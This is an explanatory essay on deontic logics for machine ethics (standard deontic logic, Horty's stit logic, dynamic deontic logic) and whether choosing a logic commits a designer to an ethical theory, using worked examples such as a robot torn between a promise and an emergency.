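# Deontic logics for artificial agents: which ethical theories they encode, and whether the logic fixes the ethics

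## Deontic logic, ethical theory and what it means for one to encode the other

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition, such as those containing "must", "may" or "ought". If you must lock the door, for instance, it seems to follow that you may lock it, and that leaving it unlocked is forbidden. A deontic logic gives exact rules for such inferences. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established the subject as a branch of symbolic logic in 1951, largely by applying to obligation what logicians had worked out about necessity and possibility.

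An ethical theory is a general account of which acts are right and why. Ethical theories differ on what our duties are, and one might expect a logic to be neutral between them, used only to work out what follows from duties we already accept.

Some researchers propose that machines use deontic logics to decide how to act, and there are many to choose from. Deontic stit ("sees to it that") logic is about what an agent brings about. Dynamic deontic logic adapts a logic of computer programs, input/output logic treats norms as rules that turn facts into duties, and prioritised default logic ranks rules that have exceptions. It matters whether any of these logics encodes an ethical theory, because an engineer who picked such a logic for technical reasons would also be making a moral choice, perhaps without noticing.

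### Standard deontic logic

The usual point of comparison for all of these is an older and simpler system, standard deontic logic. It adds one symbol to ordinary propositional logic, the operator O. Where p is any sentence, Op reads "it is obligatory that p". Permission and prohibition need no symbols of their own, because O and negation (¬) are enough to define them:

- Pp, "it is permitted that p", abbreviates ¬O¬p: there is no obligation that p be false.
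- Fp, "it is forbidden that p", abbreviates O¬p: there is an obligation that p be false.

*Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) defines the semantics using a set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be. Each world w has at least one ideal alternative in the set. Op is true at w when p is true in all of w's ideal alternatives. It follows that Pp is true at w when p is true in at least one of them, and Fp when p is true in none. A world need not be among its own ideal alternatives, so something can be obligatory and still not happen.

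The proof system takes all the tautologies of propositional logic and adds two axioms:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → ¬O¬p

It also has two rules. Modus ponens derives q from p and p → q, and necessitation derives the theorem Op from any theorem p. A theorem is any formula one can reach in this way.

Both axioms hold in the semantics. K holds because if p → q and p are true in every ideal alternative, then q is too. D holds because every world is required to have at least one ideal alternative. If p and ¬p were both obligatory at w, both would have to be true in an ideal alternative of w, which is impossible. D therefore excludes conflicting obligations.

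Necessitation has the odd result that it is obligatory that it either rains or does not rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) treats the rule as a convenience that keeps the system within a well-studied class of logics, and describes K, D and necessitation as all open to challenge. Since (a ∧ b) → a is a tautology, necessitation also gives O((a ∧ b) → a), and K then gives O(a ∧ b) → Oa. For example, if I ought to accept an invitation and behave well, then I ought to accept it.

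Pigozzi and van der Torre point to two limitations that have driven much later work. First, worlds are either ideal or not, so the logic cannot compare a small violation with a large one. Second, the formulas express obligations without showing the norms they come from, so "The robot ought to go to Ana" looks the same whether the obligation comes from a promise, a law or an order.

### The robot, Ana and Ben

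Suppose that a robot has promised Ana to bring her medicine by noon. On the way it finds Ben, who has collapsed. It can continue to Ana or help Ben, but it cannot do both. A passer-by may or may not call an ambulance, and the robot's choice has no influence on that. The designer gives the four possible outcomes these values:

| | Passer-by calls an ambulance | Passer-by does not call |
|---|---|---|
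| Robot continues to Ana | 10 | 0 |
| Robot helps Ben | 8 | 6 |

Higher numbers are better. Zero is the bottom of the scale, where nobody helps Ben, and does not mean that Ana's medicine is worthless.

The case adapts an example from Ross (1930), *What Makes Right Acts Right?*. Ross imagined that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident, or bring relief to its victims, by breaking the promise. Almost everyone agrees that he may break it, but ethical theories disagree about why, which is the question that interested Ross. Ana's medicine matters much more than Ross's appointment, so here the verdict may be in doubt as well.

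### The ethical theories

According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, counting everyone, than any alternative open to the agent. The robot's promise therefore matters only through the effects of keeping or breaking it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the wider view that rightness depends only on consequences, whatever counts as good.

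Rule utilitarians select rules by the total benefit they bring and then judge acts by those rules, as *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* puts it. An act can therefore be wrong even if it would have done more good than any other act on that occasion.

Kantian ethics begins with a person's maxim, the principle on which they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* presents Kant's best-known test in four steps: state the maxim, imagine it as a law of nature for all rational agents, ask whether such a world is conceivable, and ask whether one could rationally will to act on the maxim in it. Making a promise with no intention of keeping it fails at the third step and violates a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions for the sake of inclination. A policy of never helping others fails at the fourth and violates an imperfect duty to help sometimes and to some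 extent. The robot made its promise in good faith, so Kant's example of the lying promise does not settle its case.

Ross thought that Kant and the utilitarians had both made morality too simple. He held that a promise, a debt or another person's distress each creates a prima facie duty, which would be the agent's actual duty if no other morally significant feature of the situation counted against it. When such duties conflict, the agent has to judge which is more pressing, and Ross denied that this judgement can be derived from any principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he did hold that keeping promises generally weighs more than promoting the general good.

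Particularists go further and doubt that morality depends on principles at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) traces their main argument through the work of the philosopher Jonathan Dancy: a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it, or not count at all, in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is sometimes a reason to make it and sometimes a reason to keep quiet. On this view, even Ross overgeneralises in his list of prima facie duties.

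These theories can be hard to identify in a machine because a theory of what makes acts right need not be a procedure for deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) observes that consequentialists almost never recommend calculating the best act on each occasion. Agents often lack the information, gathering it can take more effort than the decision is worth, people miscalculate, and trust might break down if everyone knew that others would break promises whenever they calculated that doing so was best. Most act consequentialists therefore advise following ordinary rules such as "Don't break your promises". A robot that runs on such rules might have been designed by an act utilitarian, a rule utilitarian or a follower of Ross, and its program would not show which.

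### Theorems, truth conditions and moral content

Dividing a formal system into three layers helps show where an ethical theory could enter it. The theorems are the formulas that hold in the logic regardless of the facts or the user's moral views. The truth conditions are the semantic requirements for an ought-statement to be true. The moral content is what a designer has to supply: values of outcomes, norms, priorities, or a description of what counts as a violation. In standard deontic logic, the theorems are K, D and everything derivable from them, the truth condition for Op is that p holds in all ideal alternatives, and the moral content is the selection of ideal worlds.

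The same theorems can come from different truth conditions. Another semantics for standard deontic logic ranks all worlds from better to worse and makes Op true when p holds in all the best ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it yields the same theorems as the semantics based on acceptable worlds. Yet "true in all the best worlds" sounds like a doctrine about producing good outcomes, unlike "true in all the acceptable worlds".

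Moral content can vary even more freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an absurd but still consequentialist theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. A designer could rank worlds by that number, and every theorem of standard deontic logic would still hold.

Whether a principle is a theorem of the logic or content added by the designer is partly a matter of choice. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, discuss a student who has a duty to hand in an assignment, from which it seems to follow that the student may hand it in. In standard deontic logic (which they call KD), this step is axiom D. In first-order logic, the general-purpose logic of "all" and "some", the step is valid only if someone adds the principle as an extra premise. Before blaming or crediting a logic for a moral result, one has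 to check whether the principle behind it came from the logic or from the designer.

A logic can encode an ethical theory in three senses. It presupposes the theory if anyone who accepts the logic's theorems is committed to the theory. It states the theory if its truth condition for "ought" is the theory's own criterion of right action. For example, a semantics on which "the robot ought to help Ben" is true exactly when helping Ben does the most good would state a form of act consequentialism, even if no theorem mentioned good or bad. Finally, a logic merely represents the theory if some choice of moral content gives the theory's verdicts while other choices give the verdicts of its rivals.

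Representation is the weakest of these relations and is easy to achieve. Several philosophers have argued that any plausible moral theory can be represented as a version of consequentialism, given a suitable account of which outcomes are good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the label then means little. The translation also works in the other direction. In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, Sileno and Zurek (2026) show how to recast an agent that maximises a value as one that obeys duties, by writing an obligation for each situation to perform whichever act scores highest. They call the result lossy. The agent still picks the same acts, but it no longer uses the scores, which it could have revised as it learned about the acts' effects. A logic that "can express" Kant or Mill may therefore have no particular connection to either.

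### Three claims about what a logic fixes

The idea that the logic fixes the ethics can also mean several things. The strong fixing claim is that the logic alone, without moral content, settles which acts are obligatory. Standard deontic logic is a clear counterexample. If we describe the robot's situation in full but leave open which worlds are ideal, we can build one model in which the robot helps Ben in every ideal alternative and another in which it continues to Ana in every ideal alternative. All the theorems hold in both models. By itself, the logic makes only logical truths obligatory, and these don't settle whether the robot ought to help Ben or continue to Ana. Adding the axiom O(Op → p), roughly "obligations ought to be fulfilled", makes something obligatory that is not a logical truth, but it doesn't settle that question either.

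The weak fixing claim is that the logic rules out some ethical theories that people seriously hold. Many philosophers would regard that as a defect. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, calls the underlying view a neutrality thesis: a deontic logic should be compatible with competing ethical theories and leave the choice between them to moral argument. Nair's test case is the theorem O(a ∧ b) → Oa. Some consequentialists reject it because a guest who ought to accept an invitation and behave well may be certain to behave badly after accepting, in which case they deny that the guest ought to accept. The neutrality objection requires only that theirs is a genuine ethical theory, not that it is correct. Nair does not accept the thesis, and regards logic as a very abstract theory of reality that has to answer to moral arguments as well as all other evidence.

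The practical fixing claim is that changing the logic can change what a machine does even when the facts and the moral content stay the same. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) gives an example from European data protection law. In the example, personal data must be processed lawfully, lawfully processed data must be kept, and unlawfully processed data must be erased. The last rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once another obligation has been violated. Now suppose somebody has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

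In standard deontic logic, the rules on lawful processing and on keeping the data combine, by axiom K, into a duty to keep Peter's data, while the violation triggers a duty to erase them. By axiom D these two duties contradict each other, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Benzmüller and colleagues used theorem provers, programs that search for formal proofs, to test whether a bystander called Mary ought to be killed, and the provers found a proof that she should be. They then moved to system E, a logic that takes "if q, then p is obligatory" as a basic form of statement and evaluates it using a ranking of worlds. The contradiction disappeared, and the software found a situation in which all the rules hold and there is no duty to kill Mary.

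The example supports the practical claim, with two reservations. First, the researchers had to rewrite the conditional rules in the notation of system E, so the moral content was meant to stay the same, but its exact formulation changed. Second, the remedy has a drawback. As Pigozzi and van der Torre point out, logics that treat conditional obligation in this way do not allow detachment, which is the step from "if the data were processed unlawfully, they ought to be erased" and the fact of unlawful processing to the plain conclusion that they ought to be erased. A machine that has to act will need detachment or some substitute for it.

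Farjami and colleagues measured a milder effect. They had language models translate 103 pieces of moral and everyday reasoning into four different logics and passed the results to a theorem prover, with up to three rounds of correction. GPT-4o did best with standard deontic logic, producing a verified explanation in 77.67% of cases, while both models in the study struggled with first-order logic. The experiment tested what a prover could verify, and no machine acted on the results. But if a robot may do only what it can prove permissible, as one early proposal had it, then differences in what it can prove change how it acts.

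### Why machines raise the question

People can keep promises and help strangers without choosing a logic, but the designer of a machine that reasons about its obligations must choose one. Benzmüller and colleagues describe an architecture in which a planning program suggests actions and a separate ethical reasoner checks them against a stored moral or legal theory before the machine carries them out. They divide the work into three levels, for the logic, the theory and the application. The first step on the lowest level is "Select a logic or logic combination". Work can start from the moral theory instead, but the designer must still write the theory down in some logic before the machine can reason with it.

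In practice, such decisions depend partly on convenience. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) used standard deontic logic to model ethical codes for multi-agent systems, and translated the logic into a form that an existing theorem prover could handle, which made it easier to embed in other software. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) found other systems whose designers chose no ethical theory and left that choice to the user. This works only to the extent that the underlying logic can accommodate the user's choice.

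Most current work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend, shapes a model's behaviour through training and written instructions, so it does not face the choice in this form. Sileno and Zurek find that "remarkably little" of the research on formal norms has carried over into this work. Some hybrid systems, however, place symbolic rules of obligation and prohibition around a trained model, and their builders have to decide what follows from those rules.

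Benzmüller and colleagues advise designers to explore which theorems their chosen logic implies and compare these with their expectations. If the two do not match, the designer changes the logic.

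## Deontic stit logic and utilitarianism

The formulas of standard deontic logic express what ought to be the case. They can express that Ben ought to get help, but not that the robot is the one who ought to help him. Deontic stit logic adds agents, the choices open to them, and a way to compare those choices. Most later work starts from the version that the philosopher John Horty developed in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). Horty combined a theory of action from the logicians Belnap, Perloff and Xu with numerical values for possible courses of events.

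### Moments, histories and choices

This logic represents time as a tree of moments, ordered from earlier to later, in which each moment has only one past but may have many futures. A history is a complete path through the tree, or one full way events could unfold. Several histories can pass through the same moment, and a sentence such as "Ben will recover" may be true on some of them and false on others. Formulas are therefore true or false at a pair m/h, where m is a moment and h is a history that passes through it.

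An agent can rarely pick out a single history, because what happens also depends on other agents and on chance. A choice in stit logic is therefore a set of histories, those that are still possible once the agent has acted. The choices open to an agent at m partition the histories through m, so each of these histories belongs to exactly one choice. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) lists two further conditions. First, an agent cannot choose now between two histories that only divide later. Second, agents choose independently, so every combination of choices they could make at the same moment leaves at least one history open.

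Four histories pass through the moment at which the robot finds Ben:

| History | Robot | Passer-by | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | continues to Ana | calls an ambulance | 10 |
| h2 | continues to Ana | does not call | 0 |
| h3 | helps Ben | calls an ambulance | 8 |
| h4 | helps Ben | does not call | 6 |

The robot can continue, which is the set {h1, h2}, or help, which is the set {h3, h4}. The passer-by's choices are {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}. Each of the robot's choices shares exactly one history with each of the passer-by's, so the independence condition holds.

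The formula [r]A means "the robot sees to it that A". It is true at m/h if A is true on every history in the choice the robot makes on h. For example, "Ben gets help" is true on h1, h3 and h4. On h3 the robot sees to it that Ben gets help, because its choice leaves only h3 and h4 open and Ben gets help on both. On h1 Ben also gets help, but the robot does not see to it, because continuing also leaves open h2, on which Ben gets no help.

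Logicians call this operator cstit, after Brian Chellas, who introduced a similar one. Oddly, it implies that the robot sees to it that two and two make four, since that is true on every history. A deliberative version, dstit, avoids this by also requiring that A be false on at least one history through m.

### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

Once histories have values, there is an easy way to define obligations. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10*, a page of course notes, translates a claim about what Anne ought to do into one about what ought to be the case: it ought to be that she brings about A. This is written O[a]A and is true at a moment if Anne sees to it that A on all the best histories through that moment.

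Horty rejected this translation because of a gambling example, which Bartha (2002), reviewing *Agency and Deontic Logic*, calls simple but completely convincing. You have five dollars and can either keep them or bet them, double or nothing, on a coin toss. The best history is the one on which you gamble and win ten, so it ought to be that you gamble. Yet most people would deny that you ought to gamble. The calculation does not use probabilities, so the result would be the same if the coin almost always made you lose.

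The robot's case has the same structure. In the best history, h1, the robot continues to Ana and the passer-by calls an ambulance. So it ought to be that the robot continues, even if people on that street never call ambulances.

Bartha points out that winning ten dollars is the best outcome only from the gambler's point of view. If the bookmaker's money counts just as much, all outcomes are equally good and the example fails. Bartha suggests replacing it with a decision on whether to allow research that might bring cheap energy or a nuclear disaster. The robot's case also avoids the problem if its numbers measure how good each outcome is for everyone.

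### The dominance ought

Horty's alternative compares choices instead of histories. In an earlier paper, *Agency and obligation*, Horty had adapted the comparison from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, set out the definition in full for agents with finitely many choices:

1. A state is a combination of choices by all the other agents. The robot faces two states: the passer-by calls, or the passer-by does not.
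2. For sets of histories X and Y, X ≤ Y if every history in Y has at least as high a value as every history in X.
3. A choice K′ weakly dominates a choice K if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every state S. In other words, K′ does at least as well whatever the others do.
4. K′ strictly dominates K if K′ weakly dominates K and K does not weakly dominate K′.
5. A choice is optimal if no available choice strictly dominates it.
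6. The agent ought to see to it that A, written ⊙[r]A for the robot, if A is true on every history in every optimal choice.

This removes the duty to gamble. Gambling leaves you with ten dollars if the coin lands the right way and nothing if it doesn't, while declining leaves you with five either way. Neither choice dominates the other, so neither is obligatory.

The definition needs repair when an agent has infinitely many choices. Suppose that an agent may pick any whole number and that bigger numbers are better. Every choice is then worse than some other, so no choice is optimal, and step 6 would make everything obligatory, because there is no optimal choice to serve as a counterexample. Van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, give the more general condition. For every choice K that does not guarantee A, there must be a choice K′ such that

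- K′ strictly dominates K,
- K′ guarantees A, and
- every choice that weakly dominates K′ guarantees A too.

The logician Yuko Murakami uses the whole-number example in the slides *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (2007). Under the general condition, the agent ought to pick a number above 2, because 3 is better than any smaller number and every number better than 3 is also above 2. The agent has no obligation to pick an even number, because for every even number there is a better odd one.

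### The robot's verdict

Continuing is better than helping if the passer-by calls (10 against 8), but helping is better if the passer-by does not call (6 against 0). Neither choice dominates the other, so both are optimal, and the robot has no obligation to choose one over the other.

The logic is sometimes less permissive. Suppose that the robot could also stand still, with a value of 7 if the passer-by calls and 0 otherwise. Continuing would strictly dominate standing still, because it does better in one state and equally well in the other. The robot would therefore be obligated to continue or help, but the choice between them would be left open.

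Dominance does not depend on how much is at stake or how likely each state is. If the value of helping when nobody calls rose from 6 to a million, the robot would still be free to walk past, as long as continuing remained slightly better in the state where the passer-by calls. But raising the value of helping in that state from 8 to 10 would make helping dominant and therefore obligatory.

The verdict also changes if the robot can count on the passer-by to call. Calling gives 10 instead of 0 if the robot continues, and 8 instead of 6 if it helps, so calling dominates and the passer-by ought to call. If the robot assumes the passer-by will call, only h1 and h3 remain, and the robot ought to continue to Ana. *Deontic Reasoning with Incomplete Trust* (Bentzen, 2011) generalises Horty's ought along these lines, using the game-theoretic idea that an agent may expect others to choose rationally.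 Bentzen presents cases in which such trust makes the world better and others in which it doesn't. In this example, all the harm falls on Ben if the passer-by doesn't call.

### Act and rule utilitarianism

Horty's book separately treats what it calls orthodox act utilitarianism, which evaluates an agent's choices given what the other agents in fact do. If the passer-by calls, the robot ought to continue, and if the passer-by does not, it ought to help. This theory is closer to act utilitarianism as philosophers usually state it. It also means that the robot may have a duty without being able to find out what it is.

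Rule-utilitarian principles fit into the same framework because it covers groups as well as individuals. One version of such a principle requires each member of a group to do their part in the group's best combination of choices. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, give the example of two cyclists, Jade and Kai, who ride towards each other. They avoid a collision if both keep left or both keep right. We assign a value of 2 to both keeping left, which is also the law, 1 to both keeping right, and 0 to a collision.

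Suppose that Jade and Kai both keep right. Under orthodox act utilitarianism, both act rightly, since either would cause a crash by switching to the left. Under the rule-utilitarian principle, both act wrongly, because the best pattern is for everyone to keep left. The dominance theory yields no obligation, because each cyclist's best choice depends on the other's. If both keep left instead, they act rightly under both act and rule utilitarianism.

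Bartha reports a general result of Horty's about such cases. Versions of act and rule utilitarianism can disagree about which acts are right, but one can define plausible versions that agree on at least one right act whenever each classifies some act as right. The result does not guarantee that agents will choose such an act, because if two act utilitarians both keep to the right, neither has a reason to change sides alone.

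### Acting without knowing

To decide now, an agent needs an ought that depends on what it knows or believes. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) retells three puzzles about this that Horty himself devised. Someone places a coin on a table and hides it. You may bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. A correct bet wins €10 and a wrong one wins nothing.

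In the first puzzle, you get €5 for not betting. The coin is already lying there, so one of the two bets is certain to win and is the only optimal choice. You therefore know that you ought to bet, even though you don't know which bet will win and could end up with nothing. In the second puzzle, you get €10 for not betting. Taking the money is sensible, but the correct bet is equally good, so you don't know that you ought to refrain from betting. In the third, you get nothing for not betting. You then know that you ought to win, but this doesn't help you decide how to bet.

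Ramírez Abarca and Broersen solve the puzzles by separating an objective ought from a subjective one. The objective ought is Horty's. For the subjective ought, one act dominates another only if it does at least as well in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. When not betting pays €5, none of the three acts dominates another, so you have no subjective obligation to bet. When it pays €10, not betting dominates both bets, and you subjectively ought to refrain. When it pays nothing, both bets dominate not betting. You subjectively ought to bet, but you have no subjective obligation to win, since neither bet guarantees a win.

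Small differences in such definitions can change which acts are obligatory. The 2019 paper leaves out Horty's division into states and compares every outcome of one act with every outcome of the other. The 2021 paper restores the division. If the robot's 8 became a 10, helping would be obligatory under Horty's definition, because it would do at least as well as continuing in each state. Under the 2019 definition it would not be obligatory, because helping can end at 6 and continuing can end at 10.

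The same paper adds a belief-based ought, which depends on probabilities. An agent's expected value for an act is the sum of the values of the histories the act might lead to, each multiplied by the probability the agent assigns to that history. The agent ought, in this sense, to see to it that A if, in all the situations the agent can't distinguish, A is a consequence of every act with the highest expected value.

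Let p be the probability that the passer-by calls an ambulance. The robot's expected values are:

- continuing: 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p
- helping: 8p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 2p

The two acts have the same expected value, 7.5, when 8p = 6, or p = 0.75. Below that, the robot ought to help Ben, and above it, the robot ought to continue to Ana. At exactly 0.75, it may do either. With the same values, the dominance theory did not determine which act the robot ought to do. The difference comes entirely from adding probabilities and changing the truth condition for "ought".

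Ramírez Abarca and Broersen illustrate all three oughts with a case inspired by the film *The Verdict*. A patient who needs surgery has just eaten, and the anaesthetic is safe on an empty stomach but deadly otherwise. Because of a mistake in the chart, the anaesthetist thinks it unlikely that the patient has just eaten. Objectively, she ought to withhold the anaesthetic. Subjectively, she has no obligation either way, because giving it and withholding it are each better in one of the situations she can't rule out. In the belief-based sense, she ought to give the anaesthetic, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen treat this as a good reason to excuse her for the patient's death.

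What the anaesthetist ought to do depends heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. The example assigns 1 to a successful anaesthetic, 0 to withholding it and −1 to the patient's death. With these values, she ought to go ahead whenever she thinks it more likely than not that the patient's stomach is empty, even at a 49% risk of killing the patient. The logic would work equally well if death counted as −1,000, but she would then have to be more than 99.9% sure that the stomach is empty.

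### One value for everyone

All these theories assign a single number to each history. Bartha considers this emphasis on utilitarianism the book's main limitation. It amounts to assuming that outcomes can be completely ranked by social welfare and that each agent ranks them the same way. Bartha thinks only a utilitarian could justify this assumption.

In Horty's models, the assumption rules out conflicts such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two people does better by letting the other down, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Horty proves that if a group makes the best collective choice, in the orthodox act-utilitarian sense, each member is also making an optimal individual choice. If Jade and Kai share one scale of values, neither can gain by preventing the outcome that is best for both.

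Bartha proposes letting the ranking of histories differ between agents or groups, and letting a ranking be partial, so that some outcomes are neither better than, worse than, nor as good as others. These changes would make room for contractarian theories, which derive moral rules from what people with different interests could agree on.

In the robot's case, Ana would rank h2 near the top because she gets her medicine, and Ben would rank it at the bottom because nobody helps him. The zero in the designer's table doesn't show this disagreement. If we ranked one history above another only when it was better for both people, many pairs of histories would have no ranking. One act would then seldom dominate another, and the robot would have fewer obligations. A designer who wanted a verdict would have to state how to weigh Ana's interests against Ben's, whereas a single number for each history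 lets them leave that weighting unstated.

### Murakami's axioms and what they leave open

Murakami gave Horty's dominance logic a complete set of axioms in 2004. Van Berkel and Lyon write out a version of them as part of a larger system. □A means that A is settled, so that no choice by anyone at this moment could make it false, and ◇A means that A is possible. The operators □ and [i], where i is any agent, obey the usual laws of necessity. The axioms specific to obligation and choice are these:

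- ⊙[i](A → B) → (⊙[i]A → ⊙[i]B). This is axiom K of standard deontic logic, applied to an agent's obligations.
- □A → ([i]A ∧ ⊙[i]A). Agents see to whatever is settled, and also ought to see to it.
- ⊙[i]A → ◇[i]A. If an agent ought to see to something, the agent can. This is one of several readings of "ought implies can".
- ◇⊙[i]A → □⊙[i]A. What an agent ought to do at a moment does not vary with the history.
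- □([i]A → [i]B) → (⊙[i]A → ⊙[i]B). If every choice that guarantees A also guarantees B, then an obligation to see to A brings with it an obligation to see to B.
- (◇[1]A₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇[n]Aₙ) → ◇([1]A₁ ∧ … ∧ [n]Aₙ). If each agent separately can see to something, they can all do so at once.

An agent's obligations can never conflict in this logic. If the robot ought to see to A and also ought to see to ¬A, then by the first axiom it ought to see to a contradiction. By "ought implies can", it would then be able to bring one about, which is impossible.

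The axioms don't mention values, and Murakami's other results show that little about them can be inferred from the theorems. Any consistent formula is true in some finite model whose only values are 0 and 1. Such a model sorts histories into good and bad without measuring how much good an outcome contains. The axioms also hold in models where each agent has its own values. All the theorems could therefore hold for a robot that ranked histories only by its own battery level, and its designer could adopt Bartha's first proposal, agent-relative rankings, without changing the axioms.

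So deontic stit logic does not presuppose utilitarianism. Its truth condition for "ought" can express a utilitarian theory, but this requires two further decisions. The first is to have Value measure everyone's welfare. Horty left this open, and suggested total utility, average utility or a measure sensitive to distribution. The second is which comparison to use. The orthodox version comes closest to classical act utilitarianism, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's version comes closest to the form that requires agents to maximise expected good. The dominance ought is more cautious than either, and few utilitarians would accept that the robot has no obligation under it if helping Ben had a value of a million. Van Berkel and Lyon later gave the logic a semantics without utilities, which raises the question of how essential utility-based readings are.

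### Robots, hospitals and cars

In 2005 Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded a proof system for Horty's logic in Athena, a program for building and checking proofs. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that, to be safe, a robot should perform an action only if it can prove, in a deontic logic chosen by humans, that the action is permissible. The robot should also perform all its obligatory actions, subject to ties and conflicts. If the automated methods give no answer, it should stop and wait for its human overseers.

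Their example has two robots in an intensive care unit. The first looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to provide organs for five other people. The second looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. There are four candidate codes:

| Code | Duties of the robots | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | The first robot ought to end life support | No |
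| J* | As J, and the second ought to delay the painkiller | No |
| O | The second robot ought not to delay the painkiller | No |
| O* | As O, and the first ought not to end life support | Yes |

The system can prove that the best outcome, in which both patients get their treatment, will come about if the robots follow O*, but not otherwise. The proofs also assume that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to do something, it does that thing. By Murakami's axioms, every obligation at a moment is settled, and agents ought to see to whatever is settled, so the assumption applies to every obligation. It amounts to saying that the robots always do their duty.

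Bringsjord and colleagues express "no preferences over ethical theories", and their system is consistent with this, even though they describe its logic as utilitarian. They encode the axioms and rules of inference but leave out the semantics, which is the part of Horty's theory that could make the logic utilitarian. The program does not calculate duties from the value of outcomes. Duties are written into the codes as premises, and J, which they call a harsh utilitarian code, is as easy to write as the humane alternative, O*.

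Their rule also wouldn't settle what the robot with Ana's medicine should do. Continuing and helping are both permissible under the dominance ought, so a test for permissibility would allow both, and some other part of the robot would have to choose between them.

Lyon and van Berkel point out that the 2005 program was not guaranteed to finish its search, did not build proofs by itself and gave no explanation when a search failed. For any formula of the logic, their own procedure returns either a proof or a counterexample. They use it to check which duties an agent has, whether a planned choice complies with them, and whether the agent can fulfil all of them together. They concede that such methods may not suit decisions a machine must make quickly.

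Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do use the values. They formalised some of the rules in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposal for how self-driving cars should behave so that no accidents happen. In one of their models, a car is behind a slower one and can stay there or overtake in the opposite lane. Every history on which it stays has a higher value than every history on which it overtakes, because staying removes the risk of a head-on collision, so the car ought to stay. If it overtakes anyway, it reaches a new moment with new choices, and there it ought to return to its lane. Branching time thus offers a natural way to treat duties that result from a violation, at least when they arise at a later moment than the violation.

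Their analysis exposed undesirable consequences of Intel's rules, and they also developed an algorithm that checks whether a system has a given obligation. They assume that all cars share one goal, but Bartha's objection has less force here than in the case of Ana and Ben, since nobody on the road wants a collision. The method might also suit reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The reward already serves as a measure of value, but the duties derived from it would be only as good as the reward.

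In *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues try to go beyond utilitarianism by giving each model two rankings of worlds, one utilitarian and one deontological (based on moral rules). By their definition, one world is ethically at least as good as another if either ranking places it at least as high. When the rankings disagree, the two worlds count as equally good, which gives a robot no guidance in choosing between them. The researchers therefore advise the user to pick one ranking as the main one and use the other to break ties.

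In the intensive care unit example, the world in which the first robot ends life support and the second delays the painkiller is the best in the researchers' utilitarian ranking and the worst in their deontological one. If the deontological ranking takes priority, both robots ought to treat their patients. In another example, a self-driving car on a bridge meets a bus that has swerved into its lane. The car ought to drive off the bridge if the utilitarian ranking takes priority, and to try to squeeze past the bus if the deontological one does. Both versions of the car use the same definition of "ought", and the researchers let the user decide which version to build.

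## Dynamic deontic logic and rules about kinds of action

Deontic stit logic has no names for actions. It can express that the robot sees to it that Ben gets help, but not that it does so by carrying him to a doctor. Many moral rules are about kinds of action, such as lying, stealing or breaking a promise. Dynamic deontic logic names actions and applies "forbidden", "permitted" and "obligatory" to them directly. It therefore seems well suited to deontological theories such as Kant's, which hold that some kinds of action are wrong even when they would have the best results.

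### Dynamic logic and the violation constant

Computer scientists developed dynamic logic to reason about the effects of running a program, but it works for other actions too. For any action α and sentence p, it has two kinds of formula:

- [α]p: p holds after every way of doing α.
- ⟨α⟩p: p holds after at least one way of doing α. This is the dual of [α]p, and abbreviates ¬[α]¬p.

In the semantics, each action links a state of the world to every state in which the action might end, and [α]p is true in a state if p is true in every state α links it to. If the robot continues to Ana, she has her medicine in every possible outcome, so [continue](Ana has her medicine) is true. Ben then gets help only if the passer-by calls an ambulance, so ⟨continue⟩(Ben gets help) is true, but [continue](Ben gets help) is not.

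In 1988 the computer scientist John-Jules Meyer used these operators to define duties. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019), a retrospective, traces the idea to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who had added a constant V to modal logic, meaning roughly that a violation has occurred. For Anderson, p is obligatory if, necessarily, V is true whenever p is false. Meyer applied the same idea to actions, writing −α for not doing α:

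- Fα (α is forbidden) means [α]V: every way of doing α leads to a violation.
- Pα (α is permitted) means ¬Fα, or equivalently ⟨α⟩¬V: some way of doing α avoids a violation.
- Oα (α is obligatory) means F(−α), or [−α]V: not doing α always leads to a violation.

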